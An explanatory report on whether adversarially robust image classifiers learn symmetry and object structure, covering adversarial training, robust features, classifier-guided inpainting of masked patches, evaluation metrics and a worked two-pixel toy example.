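# Do adversarially robust vision models learn symmetry and object structure?

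## What the question means and the ideas it rests on

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "race car" or "golden retriever". A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps its answer when someone alters the pixels slightly to fool it. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) showed that robust classifiers can also guide a simple search that fills in a missing patch of a photograph with recognisable features, although nobody trained them to generate images.

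If a grey square covers the left headlight in a photograph of a car taken from the front, and a robust model restores a headlight there, does the new headlight match the visible right one? Sandoval-Segura (2022) tried this on one hand-picked car in *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients*. A match would suggest that the model has learned something about how cars are put together, while a plausible headlight of the wrong shape would suggest only that it has learned that cars have headlights. A class template is the set of features a model adds for a class regardless of what the rest of the picture shows. The counterpart of a masked part is the visible part that mirrors it, here the right headlight.

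### Classifiers and the small changes that fool them

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network turns these numbers into class probabilities through layers of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in this arithmetic, which are called parameters. It compares each prediction with the correct label, measures the mismatch as a single number called the loss, and uses the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest change, to adjust the parameters slightly so that the loss falls. Most of the experiments below use either CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

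The same calculus works on the pixels. Hold the network fixed, compute how the loss depends on each pixel value, and shift the pixels a little in the direction that raises it. The result is often an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write the definition as two conditions on a perturbation $\delta$ of an image $x$ whose correct class is $c^*$:

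$$\arg\max_{c}\; p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

The left condition means that the most probable class is now a wrong one. The right condition means that the change, measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$, stays within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change the adversary may make.

Two measures of the size of a change to an image are common. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 4/255 lets the adversary move every value in the image by up to 1.6% of its range. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lets the adversary concentrate the budget on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. The two norms can give very different numbers for the same change. Moving all 150,528 values by 4/255, for example,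 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 6. Two typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart in $L_2$ distance, according to the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

### Adversarial training

The standard way to look for a harmful perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it, for the $L_\infty$ norm, as

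$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every value moves by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the image to the allowed set; under an $L_\infty$ budget this just means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Repeat for some number of steps, usually from a random starting point inside the budget. (The attack climbs the loss. The "descent" in the name refers to the loss with its sign reversed.)

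PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated worse perturbations could exist.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning problem:

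$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on the perturbed image when the correct label is $y$. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for example every $\delta$ whose $L_\infty$ norm is at most 4/255. The maximum over $\delta$ is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation in $S$ that gives the highest loss, which PGD solves approximately. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over image–label pairs from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The minimum over $\theta$ is the trainer's problem of finding parameters that minimize this average. Without the maximum and the $\delta$, the formula describes ordinary training.

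Each training iteration runs a few PGD steps on a batch of images, then updates the parameters on the perturbed versions. The label $y$ stays fixed, which assumes that no perturbation in $S$ changes what the image shows. The objective has no term for mirror images, missing patches or the relative positions of parts. If a robust model has learned anything about headlights, it did so because that helped keep the label stable.

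The resulting robustness is partial. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Any measured value is an upper bound, since a stronger attack may lower it. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four existing high-performing ImageNet models, trained with three-step PGD and a budget of 4/255. These models classify 71.0% to 79.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. Below, "robust model" means any adversarially trained model, whatever its robust accuracy, unless the text names another method. A "standard model" is one trained only on unperturbed images.

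### Robust and non-robust features

Why should resistance to tiny perturbations have anything to do with headlights? An influential answer came from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature very broadly, as any function $f$ from an image to a number. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

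$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

The infimum is the lowest value that the adversary can force, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations it may use. A useful but non-robust feature meets the left-hand condition but not the right-hand one. For example, a large bright disc on the front of a car might be a robust feature, while a faint pixel-level texture that happens to correlate with cars would be a non-robust one. Nothing in ordinary training favors the disc over the texture.

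Their best-known experiment isolates the faint kind. They perturbed each training image until a standard model assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. When the new labels were chosen at random, a new classifier trained on this set got 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right. It got 43.7% right when the labels followed a fixed rule, which made every visible cue point to a wrong class. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations carried information about the classes. In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only what a robust model uses, and standard training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier.

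Other papers offer different accounts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features are of little use under other ways of training, such as contrastive learning and masked image modelling, and concluded that they are closer to shortcuts than to real properties of the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, emphasize how a network stores its features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, so many tiny changes can add up to a large false signal. Adversarial training reduced superposition in their toy networks and, by an indirect measure, in an ImageNet classifier. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treats superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability,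 so both superposition and the features of the data could play a part.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect them using a toy network with 20 hidden units and 100 input features, 30 strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. This is not very surprising, because the weak features had a thirtieth of the amplitude of the strong ones. The network was also trained to reconstruct its input rather than classify it.

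On both accounts, adversarial training removes brittle cues and leaves the network relying more on larger, visible ones, such as a headlight. Neither account implies that the network relates one headlight to the other. A single headlight is good evidence for "car", and checking that the pair match adds little evidence. A second headlight may be a useful backup when an adversary has spoiled the first, but a network gets that backup by detecting headlights on both sides, without comparing them.

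### Why people in AI safety ask

We can trust a system that acts on concepts such as "bird" or "harm" only as far as its concepts match ours, and good performance on ordinary inputs does not show that they match. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the example of a classifier that seems to recognise birds but has learned an oddly shaped region of image space, full of obvious non-birds. The post describes a 2018 disagreement in which Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave such "weird squiggles" however much computing power was used, while Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work given enough capacity and data. The post leans towards Christiano's view, because perturbations that fool robust models can also change what people report seeing.

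Newer results are less encouraging. Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of images that a network assigns to one class with at least 90% confidence. For a standard ImageNet network, that set spans more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, whereas natural photographs of a class span roughly 20. They found a severe mismatch even in the most robust networks they tested. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images designed to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree, then asked 60 people to choose between the two candidate classes. Seventeen other robust models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images were deliberately difficult, so the gap may well be smaller on everyday photographs.

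Symmetry is a small, testable case of the same worry. People know that a car's headlights match, and an experimenter can check whether they also match in images a model generates.

### Four things "learning symmetry" can mean

The question is difficult in large part because "symmetry" can refer to at least four separate abilities. Here $\tau$ denotes the operation that mirrors an image left to right.

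**Reflection invariance of the output** means that a picture $x$ and its mirror image $\tau x$ get the same class scores, $f(\tau x) = f(x)$. Classifiers can learn this easily because training sets for image classification nearly always include mirrored copies with unchanged labels, as Bökman and Kahl note in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023). A network can also be perfectly invariant without having learned anything about objects, for example by giving every image the same scores.

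**Reflection equivariance of the features** is a property of the network's internal representations. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, call a representation $\phi$ equivariant if applying the reflection $\tau$ to an image $x$ changes its features in a fixed and preferably simple way, $\phi(\tau x) \approx M\phi(x)$, with the same map $M$ for every image. Typically $M$ mirrors the feature maps and swaps some channels, such as those that detect left-leaning and right-leaning edges. Invariance is the special case where $M$ is the identity, so *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) counts both invariant features and equivariant groups of features as learned equivariance.

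Bökman and Kahl found something close to the twin arrangement in the first layer of a small network whose training included mirrored copies. But a convolutional layer of random filters, each left-right symmetric, is exactly equivariant without any training, and it cannot predict what belongs under the grey square.

**Predicting one half of an object from the other** relies on which parts tend to appear together in a single picture, such as which left headlight is likely given the right one. A model can do this without being invariant to mirror reflection. For example, a model that distinguishes left-hand-drive from right-hand-drive cars must respond differently to a photograph and its mirror image, but it could still use one headlight to predict the other.

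**Recognising that an arbitrary pattern is symmetric** requires comparing distant regions, whatever they contain. A ten-line program can do this by checking each pixel against its mirror pixel, without any information about which objects are symmetric. Networks that recognise objects well can fail at it. In *Symmetry perception by deep networks*, Sundaram, Sinha and colleagues (2021) trained ImageNet-pretrained networks to distinguish symmetric from asymmetric patches of random noise, split down the middle by a blank band 0 or 4 pixels wide. When the band widened to between 14 and 18 pixels, accuracy fell by 20 to 50%, even when every layer had been retrained. People needed only a handful of examples to do the original task almost perfectly. Among the architectures the team tried, only recurrent networks, which apply the same local operation repeatedly, generalised fully.

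Later work gives no sign that networks learn to detect symmetry just by learning to recognize objects. Yang, Rahman and Yeh (2025), in *CLIPSym*, train a dedicated system to find symmetries in photographs and describe the task as an ongoing challenge. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes (small classifiers that read a frozen network's features) had to use mirror-symmetric contours to tell figure from background. Probes trained on natural images scored 0.53 to 0.57, close to chance, while those trained on the symmetric stimuli scored 0.67 to 0.82. The features therefore contain some information about symmetry that the natural-image probes did not use.

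Completion tests measure how well a model predicts one half of an image from the other. A model could fail the headlight test and still be perfectly invariant to mirroring, or pass it and still fail on random noise.

### Object structure

Matching halves are one of many regularities an object can have. In this report, an object's structure means which parts it has and where they sit relative to one another. A car seen from the side has plenty of structure (wheels below the doors, windows above them) but often little left-right symmetry.

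A classifier may need to learn very little about symmetry or object structure. Sundaram and colleagues observe that a few local patterns, such as eyes, a mouth and skin colour, are enough to identify a face with high confidence. A network that only checked for such parts would do well on ordinary photographs, and equally well if someone shuffled the parts.

Distinguishing the two kinds of network requires images with the same parts in different layouts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses 72 pairs of such images. Both images in a pair consist of the same patches, but one might look like a bear and the other like a rabbit. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model recognises both images. A network that detects only which patches are present scores zero, because it gives both images the same answer.

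## How a robust classifier fills in a masked part of an image

Filling in a masked part of an image is called inpainting, and most inpainting systems use a network trained for that purpose. Santurkar and colleagues instead use a robust classifier. Their method follows the same pixel gradient as an adversarial attack, but towards the correct class rather than away from it, and it changes mainly the masked pixels.

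### The procedure

The steps are as follows.

1. Take a test photograph, cover a square patch at a random position, and set every pixel in the patch to the average colour of the image.
2. Fix a class label $y$, such as "dog".
3. Run several hundred steps of PGD on the image to lower the objective below, keeping the result within an $L_2$ distance $\epsilon$ of the masked image.

The objective has two terms:

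$$x_I = \arg\min_{x'}\; \mathcal{L}(x', y) + \lambda\,\big\|(x - x')\odot(1-m)\big\|_2$$

Here $x$ is the masked image, including the grey patch, and $x'$ is a candidate completion. The loss $\mathcal{L}(x',y)$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y\mid x')$, which falls as the network gives label $y$ a higher probability. The mask $m$ has a 1 for each hidden pixel value and a 0 for each visible one, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so the second term measures only how much the visible pixels have changed. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term.

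If an eye appears in the patch, it is because painting an eye there lowered the classification loss. The objective has no term that compares the patch with what was there before or with the region at its mirror position, and no term that rewards smoothness or realism.

The experiment used Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into nine broad groups: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, adversarially trained with an $L_2$ budget of 3.5. The patch was 60 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, the completion budget $\epsilon$ was 21, and the optimiser took 720 steps of size 0.1. (The paper's appendix swaps the last two values, listing 0.1 as the number of steps, which must be a whole number.) None of the nine groups contains cars, so the counterpart in these images would be an eye,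 an ear or a wing rather than a headlight.

### What each choice does

Santurkar and colleagues supply the true label, but they note that the classifier can usually predict it from the masked image. If the prediction is wrong, the optimiser will add features of the wrong class, such as a cat's eye on a dog. A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asked what the same masked images would look like with other target labels. That experiment would take little compute and would be useful, because any change in the patch would have come from the label.

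The label's precision also affects how much a matching ear shows. "Dog" in Restricted ImageNet covers 118 of the original classes, mostly breeds, so the label can't explain why a restored ear matches a spaniel's visible one. With the full thousand labels, the label usually specifies the breed, so a matching ear is weaker evidence that the optimiser used the visible one.

The search is deterministic, so the same image, label and starting fill always give the same completion. Anyone who wants several completions has to vary the starting fill. A flat colour is a sensible default because it has no edges of its own. Sandoval-Segura also used a flat colour when adapting the procedure to segmentation models.

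The average color still carries some information. In a photo of a brown dog on a brown sofa, the patch starts out brown, so it looks well matched before the classifier changes anything. The average also includes the hidden pixels, about 7% of the image, so the starting color reveals a little about them. A badly chosen fill, such as bright red, would probably leave visible traces, because the budget limits how far the pixels can change from that color.

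Santurkar and colleagues say only that the penalty weight $\lambda$ is appropriately chosen. If it is too small, the optimiser also changes the visible part of the image. This would ruin a symmetry test, because the two eyes could match after the optimiser had altered the one meant as the reference.

If $\lambda$ is too large, the patch may stay grey. The reason lies in how the steps work. According to *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, the documentation of the team's code library, robustness, each $L_2$ step has a fixed length and takes only its direction from the gradient:

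$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^t - \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the whole objective, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection, which also clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is a plain norm, not a squared one, so its gradient has length $\lambda$ however slightly the visible pixels have moved. With a very large $\lambda$, almost all of each step goes into nudging visible pixels back and forth around their original values, and little reaches the patch. An experimenter can avoid both problems by dropping the penalty and setting the gradient on visible pixels to zero.

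The 720 steps of 0.1 allow a path of length 72, more than three times the budget, so the image has time to reach the limit and keep changing once it is there. With far fewer steps, the patch would hold only a faint tint. If the steps are too long, they overshoot, and the patch flickers between patterns instead of settling. Because every step has the same length, the optimiser keeps changing the patch even when the network is already confident and the raw gradient is tiny. This matters because a dog with one eye covered is usually still easy to recognise as a dog.

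The budget, a distance of 21, is six times the one used in training, but it still restricts the patch tightly. If the change is spread evenly, each of the patch's 10,800 values can move by about 0.2, a fifth of the full range. Starting from mid-grey, the optimiser could instead turn about 590 of the 3,600 pixels fully black or white if it left the rest alone. If the original content differed from the average colour by more than 0.2 (root mean square), the true patch lies outside the budget, and even a perfect model could not restore it exactly. A budget that is too small therefore gives washed-out completions, while one that is too large lets the optimiser produce images far from anything in the training data.

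**The norm.** The same library offers signed $L_\infty$ steps, which change pixels that hardly matter to the classifier as much as the ones that matter most. This tends to cover a patch in texture. Two other options have no budget and only clip the pixel values. One of them takes its steps in the Fourier basis, where an image is a sum of waves. According to the documentation, this tends to give nicer-looking pictures. Symmetry tests that use this option need caution, because some of the improvement comes from the Fourier basis and not from the classifier.

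The norm used in training can matter too. Santurkar and colleagues also turned horses into zebras and back, using classifiers trained only on those two classes. A model trained with an $L_\infty$ budget seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, so its conversion from zebra to horse went wrong. When a classifier is used to fill in a masked region, the result shows whatever features the classifier relies on, which may not be part of the object.

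### What the completions looked like

The evidence for the inpaintings is a set of pictures. In the conference version, Santurkar and colleagues show randomly chosen examples separately from selected ones, which is a useful safeguard. They describe the reconstructions as remarkably similar to the originals in semantic content. They also show failures, which they divide into "good" ones, where the patch differs from the original but fits the rest of the image, and "bad" ones, where anyone can see that the patch is wrong.

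A symmetry test would have to divide the good failures further. Suppose the optimiser gives a dog a convincing left eye that differs from the one in the photograph. That eye may match the visible right eye in size, height and colour, or it may be a generic dog's eye in a believable place. At a glance, either would count as a good failure. The team had no reason to separate the two, since they were asking whether a classifier could do image synthesis at all. They did not count how often each kind of failure occurred.

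Two reviewers also pointed out that the submission did not compare robust models with non-robust ones. This omission matters for both whole-image generation and inpainting. One reviewer noted that researchers had long produced striking pictures by optimising images against standard networks, and asked how much of the quality came from how the team initialised the search. That question concerned whole-image generation, where the team starts from random samples that already have roughly the right colours for the class. It is a weaker objection to the inpainting results, because inpainting starts from a flat patch.

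### Why a second classifier is a poor judge

Judging by eye is slow and subjective, but using another network to judge can also go wrong, as the same paper's experiments on generating whole images show. The team drew a blurry random image for each class, ran the optimiser for 60 steps with a budget of 40, and compared the results with those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on two standard scores.

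The Inception Score feeds the generated images to a classifier called Inception and rewards two things: confident predictions on individual images, and a wide spread of predicted classes across the whole set. As Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, write it,

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the prediction for one image differs from the average prediction. With a thousand classes, the score runs from 1 to 1,000. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the statistics of Inception's internal features on generated and real images, and lower is better.

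| ImageNet images | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beats BigGAN on Inception Score but does much worse on the other score, though the resolutions differ slightly (224 pixels against 256). On CIFAR-10, its Inception Score was 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22. Santurkar and colleagues convincingly attribute Inception's confidence in their ImageNet images partly to transfer between classifiers. The images are essentially adversarial examples, built to make one classifier confident, and adversarial examples often transfer to others. One reviewer took the ImageNet result as confirmation that the Inception Score is meaningless, since BigGAN's images looked much better.

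Barratt and Sharma exploited the same weakness by optimising images directly for the score. Their images reached 900.15 out of a possible 1,000 but looked no more natural. They also found that two versions of Inception with almost identical accuracy gave scores 3.5% apart on the same ImageNet photographs and 11.5% apart on CIFAR-10.

The danger is more direct for completions because the optimiser has already taken 720 steps to increase a classifier's confidence. If a second classifier then assigns a high probability to "dog" for the finished image, that is little evidence that the eye is well formed and no evidence that it matches the other eye.

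Comparing a completion with the original photograph avoids some of this. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, using 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with random masks. They ran their own optimiser and the original procedure on the same robust ResNet with the same budget of 21. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error, SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and LPIPS compares the internal features of a trained network.

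| Measure | Akhtar and colleagues' optimiser | Original procedure |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, in decibels (higher is better) | 22.31 ± 2.09 | 20.13 ± 2.53 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.188 ± 0.079 | 0.191 ± 0.093 |

The new optimiser clearly does better on the two pixel-based measures and about the same on LPIPS. It searches for one perturbation that raises the class probability on both the masked image and random blurry samples of the class. Part of the fill therefore has to raise that probability on whatever picture it is added to, which pushes the fill towards a class template. The completions were still closer to the originals, so closeness to the original is poor evidence that a fill depends on the particular image.

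It is also hard to judge either set of scores in absolute terms, because the main text reports no scores for the masked images left unfilled. A rough calculation suggests that these could score higher than the filled images. If a 60-pixel patch is left flat and its values are off by 0.25 (root mean square), the PSNR over the whole image is about 23.5 decibels, which is higher than both averages in the table. Larger masks would lower that figure. Pixel error can also be lower for a flat grey square than for a sharp eye that is slightly out of place, so a test of whether the model has learned symmetry would need a score designed for symmetry and a chance level for comparison.

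### What the classifier is not asked to do

In statistical terms, the ideal completion is a likely value for the hidden pixels given the visible ones. The procedure optimises something else. Bayes' rule splits the quantity it raises into three parts:

$$\log p(y\mid x') = \log p(x'\mid y) + \log p(y) - \log p(x')$$

The optimiser can increase the left-hand side by making the image more typical of its class, which is what we want. It can also do so by making the image less probable overall, as long as its probability falls more slowly under class $y$ than under the other classes. For example, it could exaggerate a dog's eye until the eye looks more doglike than any real dog's.

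Several groups have tried to close this gap by treating a classifier as an energy-based model, in which a lower energy means a more probable image. The energy of an image–label pair is the negative of the network's raw score for that label. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these energies on CIFAR-10. The average gap between a clean image and its adversarial version was 10.18 for a standard model and 1.46 for an adversarially trained one. But the energies of generated and real images overlapped less under adversarial training than in models trained jointly to classify and generate. Plain adversarial training therefore teaches a network to treat slightly perturbed photographs like photographs, which is a weaker ability than knowing what photographs look like.

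Adding a generative objective makes a large difference. In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine ordinary adversarial training with a second loss that teaches the network to tell real images from ones made by gradient steps on its own energy. Their largest model matches VAR-d16, a dedicated image generator, on ImageNet at 256 pixels, and they list inpainting among its uses. Their training objective captures which images are possible, but not how probable each one is. Other work uses a robust classifier to assist a separate generator. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), for example, the gradient of an adversarially trained classifier steers the generator towards a chosen class. If one of these systems filled in a masked eye to match the visible one, the generative training might be responsible, so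 the clearest evidence on what adversarial training teaches still comes from robust classifiers with no generative training.

### A two-pixel example

A toy calculation shows exactly how a class template differs from a fill that depends on the visible part of the image. The numbers are invented and do not describe any trained network.

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, each with a value between −1 (dark) and +1 (bright). The left pixel $v$ is visible, and the right pixel $h$ is hidden and starts at 0. A classifier computes a score $s$ and gives the class "car" the probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

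Suppose first that the score is linear, $s = v + h$. The loss for the label "car" is $-\log\sigma(s)$, and its gradient on the hidden pixel is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = -\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\cdot 1$$

The bracket is always positive, so the optimiser brightens $h$ whatever the visible pixel is. The value of $v$ changes only the size of the gradient, which starts at 0.27 when $v=+1$ and 0.73 when $v=-1$, and this has no effect because the steps have a fixed length. The hidden pixel therefore ends at +1 in every image, which makes the fill a class template.

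Now add an interaction between the two pixels, $s = v + h + 2vh$. The score changes with the hidden pixel at the rate

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h} = 1 + 2v$$

This is 3 when the visible pixel is +1 and −1 when the visible pixel is −1. The optimiser brightens the hidden pixel if its visible neighbour is bright and darkens it if that neighbour is dark.

| Score | Visible pixel | Score if hidden pixel is −1 | Score if hidden pixel is +1 | Fill |
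|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v + h$ | +1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| $v + h$ | −1 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| $v + h + 2vh$ | +1 | −2 | 4 | +1 |
| $v + h + 2vh$ | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The two classifiers give the same fill when the visible pixel is bright and differ only when it is dark. If 90% of cars in a test set had a bright left pixel, the linear classifier would produce a symmetric result 90% of the time without relating the pixels. Similarly, in a photograph, a model could produce a plausible, symmetric fill by restoring a standard round headlight opposite another one, without using the visible headlight. Fills that match the visible headlight across cars with different headlights must depend on the visible half, but a plausible fill in a single image does not show this dependence.

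The argument also applies to many nonlinear scores. If a binary classifier's score is the sum of a function of the visible part and a function of the hidden part, $s = a(v) + b(h)$, then the direction of its gradient on $h$ does not depend on $v$, however complicated the two functions are. For example, a network that detected headlights on the left and on the right and added up the evidence would fill in the same headlight on every car.

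A classifier can also relate two pixels without the fill showing it. If the interaction weight is reduced from 2 to 0.5, the rate becomes 1.5 for a bright visible pixel and 0.5 for a dark one. Both rates are positive, so the hidden pixel always ends bright. In this example, the fill depends on the visible pixel only if the interaction outweighs the hidden pixel's own weight. A failed completion test could therefore mean that the network has learned nothing about symmetry, or that what it has learned is weaker than its general preference for a typical headlight. Dependence can also work against symmetry. With an interaction weight of −2, the optimiser makes the hidden pixel the opposite of the visible one.

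With more than two classes there is a further complication. The cross-entropy then pushes the image away from whichever rival classes are currently most probable, and the visible part influences which ones those are. Say the hidden pixel has weight 1 in the score for "dog", 0 for "cat" and 3 for "primate", with every score linear. The push on the hidden pixel is

$$p_{\text{cat}}\,(1-0) + p_{\text{primate}}\,(1-3) = p_{\text{cat}} - 2\,p_{\text{primate}}$$

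If the visible half makes "cat" the main rival, with a probability of 0.4 against 0.1 for the other rival, the push is +0.2 and the pixel brightens. If those probabilities are swapped, the push is −0.7 and the pixel darkens. The fill now depends on the visible half, even though no score contains an interaction between the pixels. Maximising the raw score for "dog" instead of minimising the cross-entropy removes this effect from the toy model, and the robustness library accepts custom losses of this kind.

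Real networks are not linear, and their fills will nearly always depend to some extent on the visible pixels. Much of that dependence is probably local. A convolutional filter that straddles the edge of the patch responds to hidden and visible pixels together, so fur or paintwork can continue smoothly across the border without any influence from the eye or headlight on the other side of the face or car. A symmetry test therefore needs to measure whether the fill depends on the hidden part's counterpart. One way is to alter the visible eye while keeping the label, the starting fill and the pixels around the patch the same, and check whether the restored eye changes with it.

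## Why robust models fill gaps with recognisable features

A search over 10,800 hidden pixel values can lower a classifier's loss in countless ways, most of which look like faint static. The search usually produces static with a standard model, but an eye or an ear with a robust one. The results differ because the search follows the model's pixel gradient. Displayed as a picture, a standard model's gradient looks like noise, while a robust model's gradient tends to trace the parts of the object. Researchers call readable gradients like these perceptually aligned. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, note that the term has covered both gradients that highlight the relevant parts of a picture and the ability to generate images by following a gradient for many steps. They use it in both senses.

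### Robustness as a prior on features

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) treats adversarial training as a prior, meaning a preference the trainer imposes for some features over others. People ignore small perturbations, so training a network to resist them makes it more like people in this respect and pushes it towards the features they use.

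Their main experiment concerns the network's representation $R(x)$, the activations of the last layer before the class scores (2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50). They took a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$, then changed the source until its representation matched the target's:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\,\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

With a standard network, the search found an image that still looked like the source but whose representation closely matched the target's. With a robust network, the image came to resemble the target, whichever source the search started from. When the team forced the search to stay close to the source, the standard network's representation still moved almost all the way to the target's. The robust network's representation did so only when the limit was far larger than the perturbation budget used in training. Training against tiny perturbations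 had therefore changed the network's behaviour over much larger distances. The inversions also worked for photographs of classes absent from the training set.

Engstrom and colleagues also picked one of the 2,048 numbers and altered an image to make that number as large as possible. With robust networks, different starting images developed the same recognisable concept, which also appeared in the test photographs that produced the highest values of that number. The team could use this method to add "stripes" or "red limbs" to a photograph. Standard networks produced meaningless or abstract patterns. Randomly shifting and rotating the image during the search improved these patterns somewhat, but the team objects that such constraints make it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network itself.

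The evidence is mostly pictures from ResNet-50s trained on Restricted ImageNet, with similar results on the full ImageNet. These pictures are good evidence that robust representations keep much of a photograph's appearance, but weaker evidence about completion. Inversion gives the search far more information, because the target representation comes from a whole photograph with both eyes in it, whereas completion starts from one visible eye and a class label. A network that stored each eye separately could do well at inversion without being able to predict one eye from the other.

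### Gradients that stay close to natural images

The prior explains why robust networks drop features that people can't see, but not why the remaining gradient should look like part of an animal. Srinivas and colleagues try to explain this geometrically.

Natural images take up a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. A common idealisation places them on a thin curved sheet called the data manifold. Slightly darkening the fur in a photograph of a dog moves the image along the sheet, while adding faint random static moves it off. The proposal is that robust networks respond much less to changes that leave the sheet, and that this is why their gradients contain recognisable features.

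The link between the two properties takes only a few lines. Let $f$ be the network's output for one class and $u$ a small random perturbation with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. To a first approximation, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ equals $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. If we keep only $u_{\text{off}}$, the part of the perturbation that points off the sheet, the average square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$. Dividing one by the other gives, as $\sigma$ goes to zero,

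$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The left side measures how sensitive the network is to changes off the sheet, and the right side is the share of the squared gradient that points off the sheet. Since they are equal, a network is insensitive to off-sheet noise exactly when its gradient lies along the sheet.

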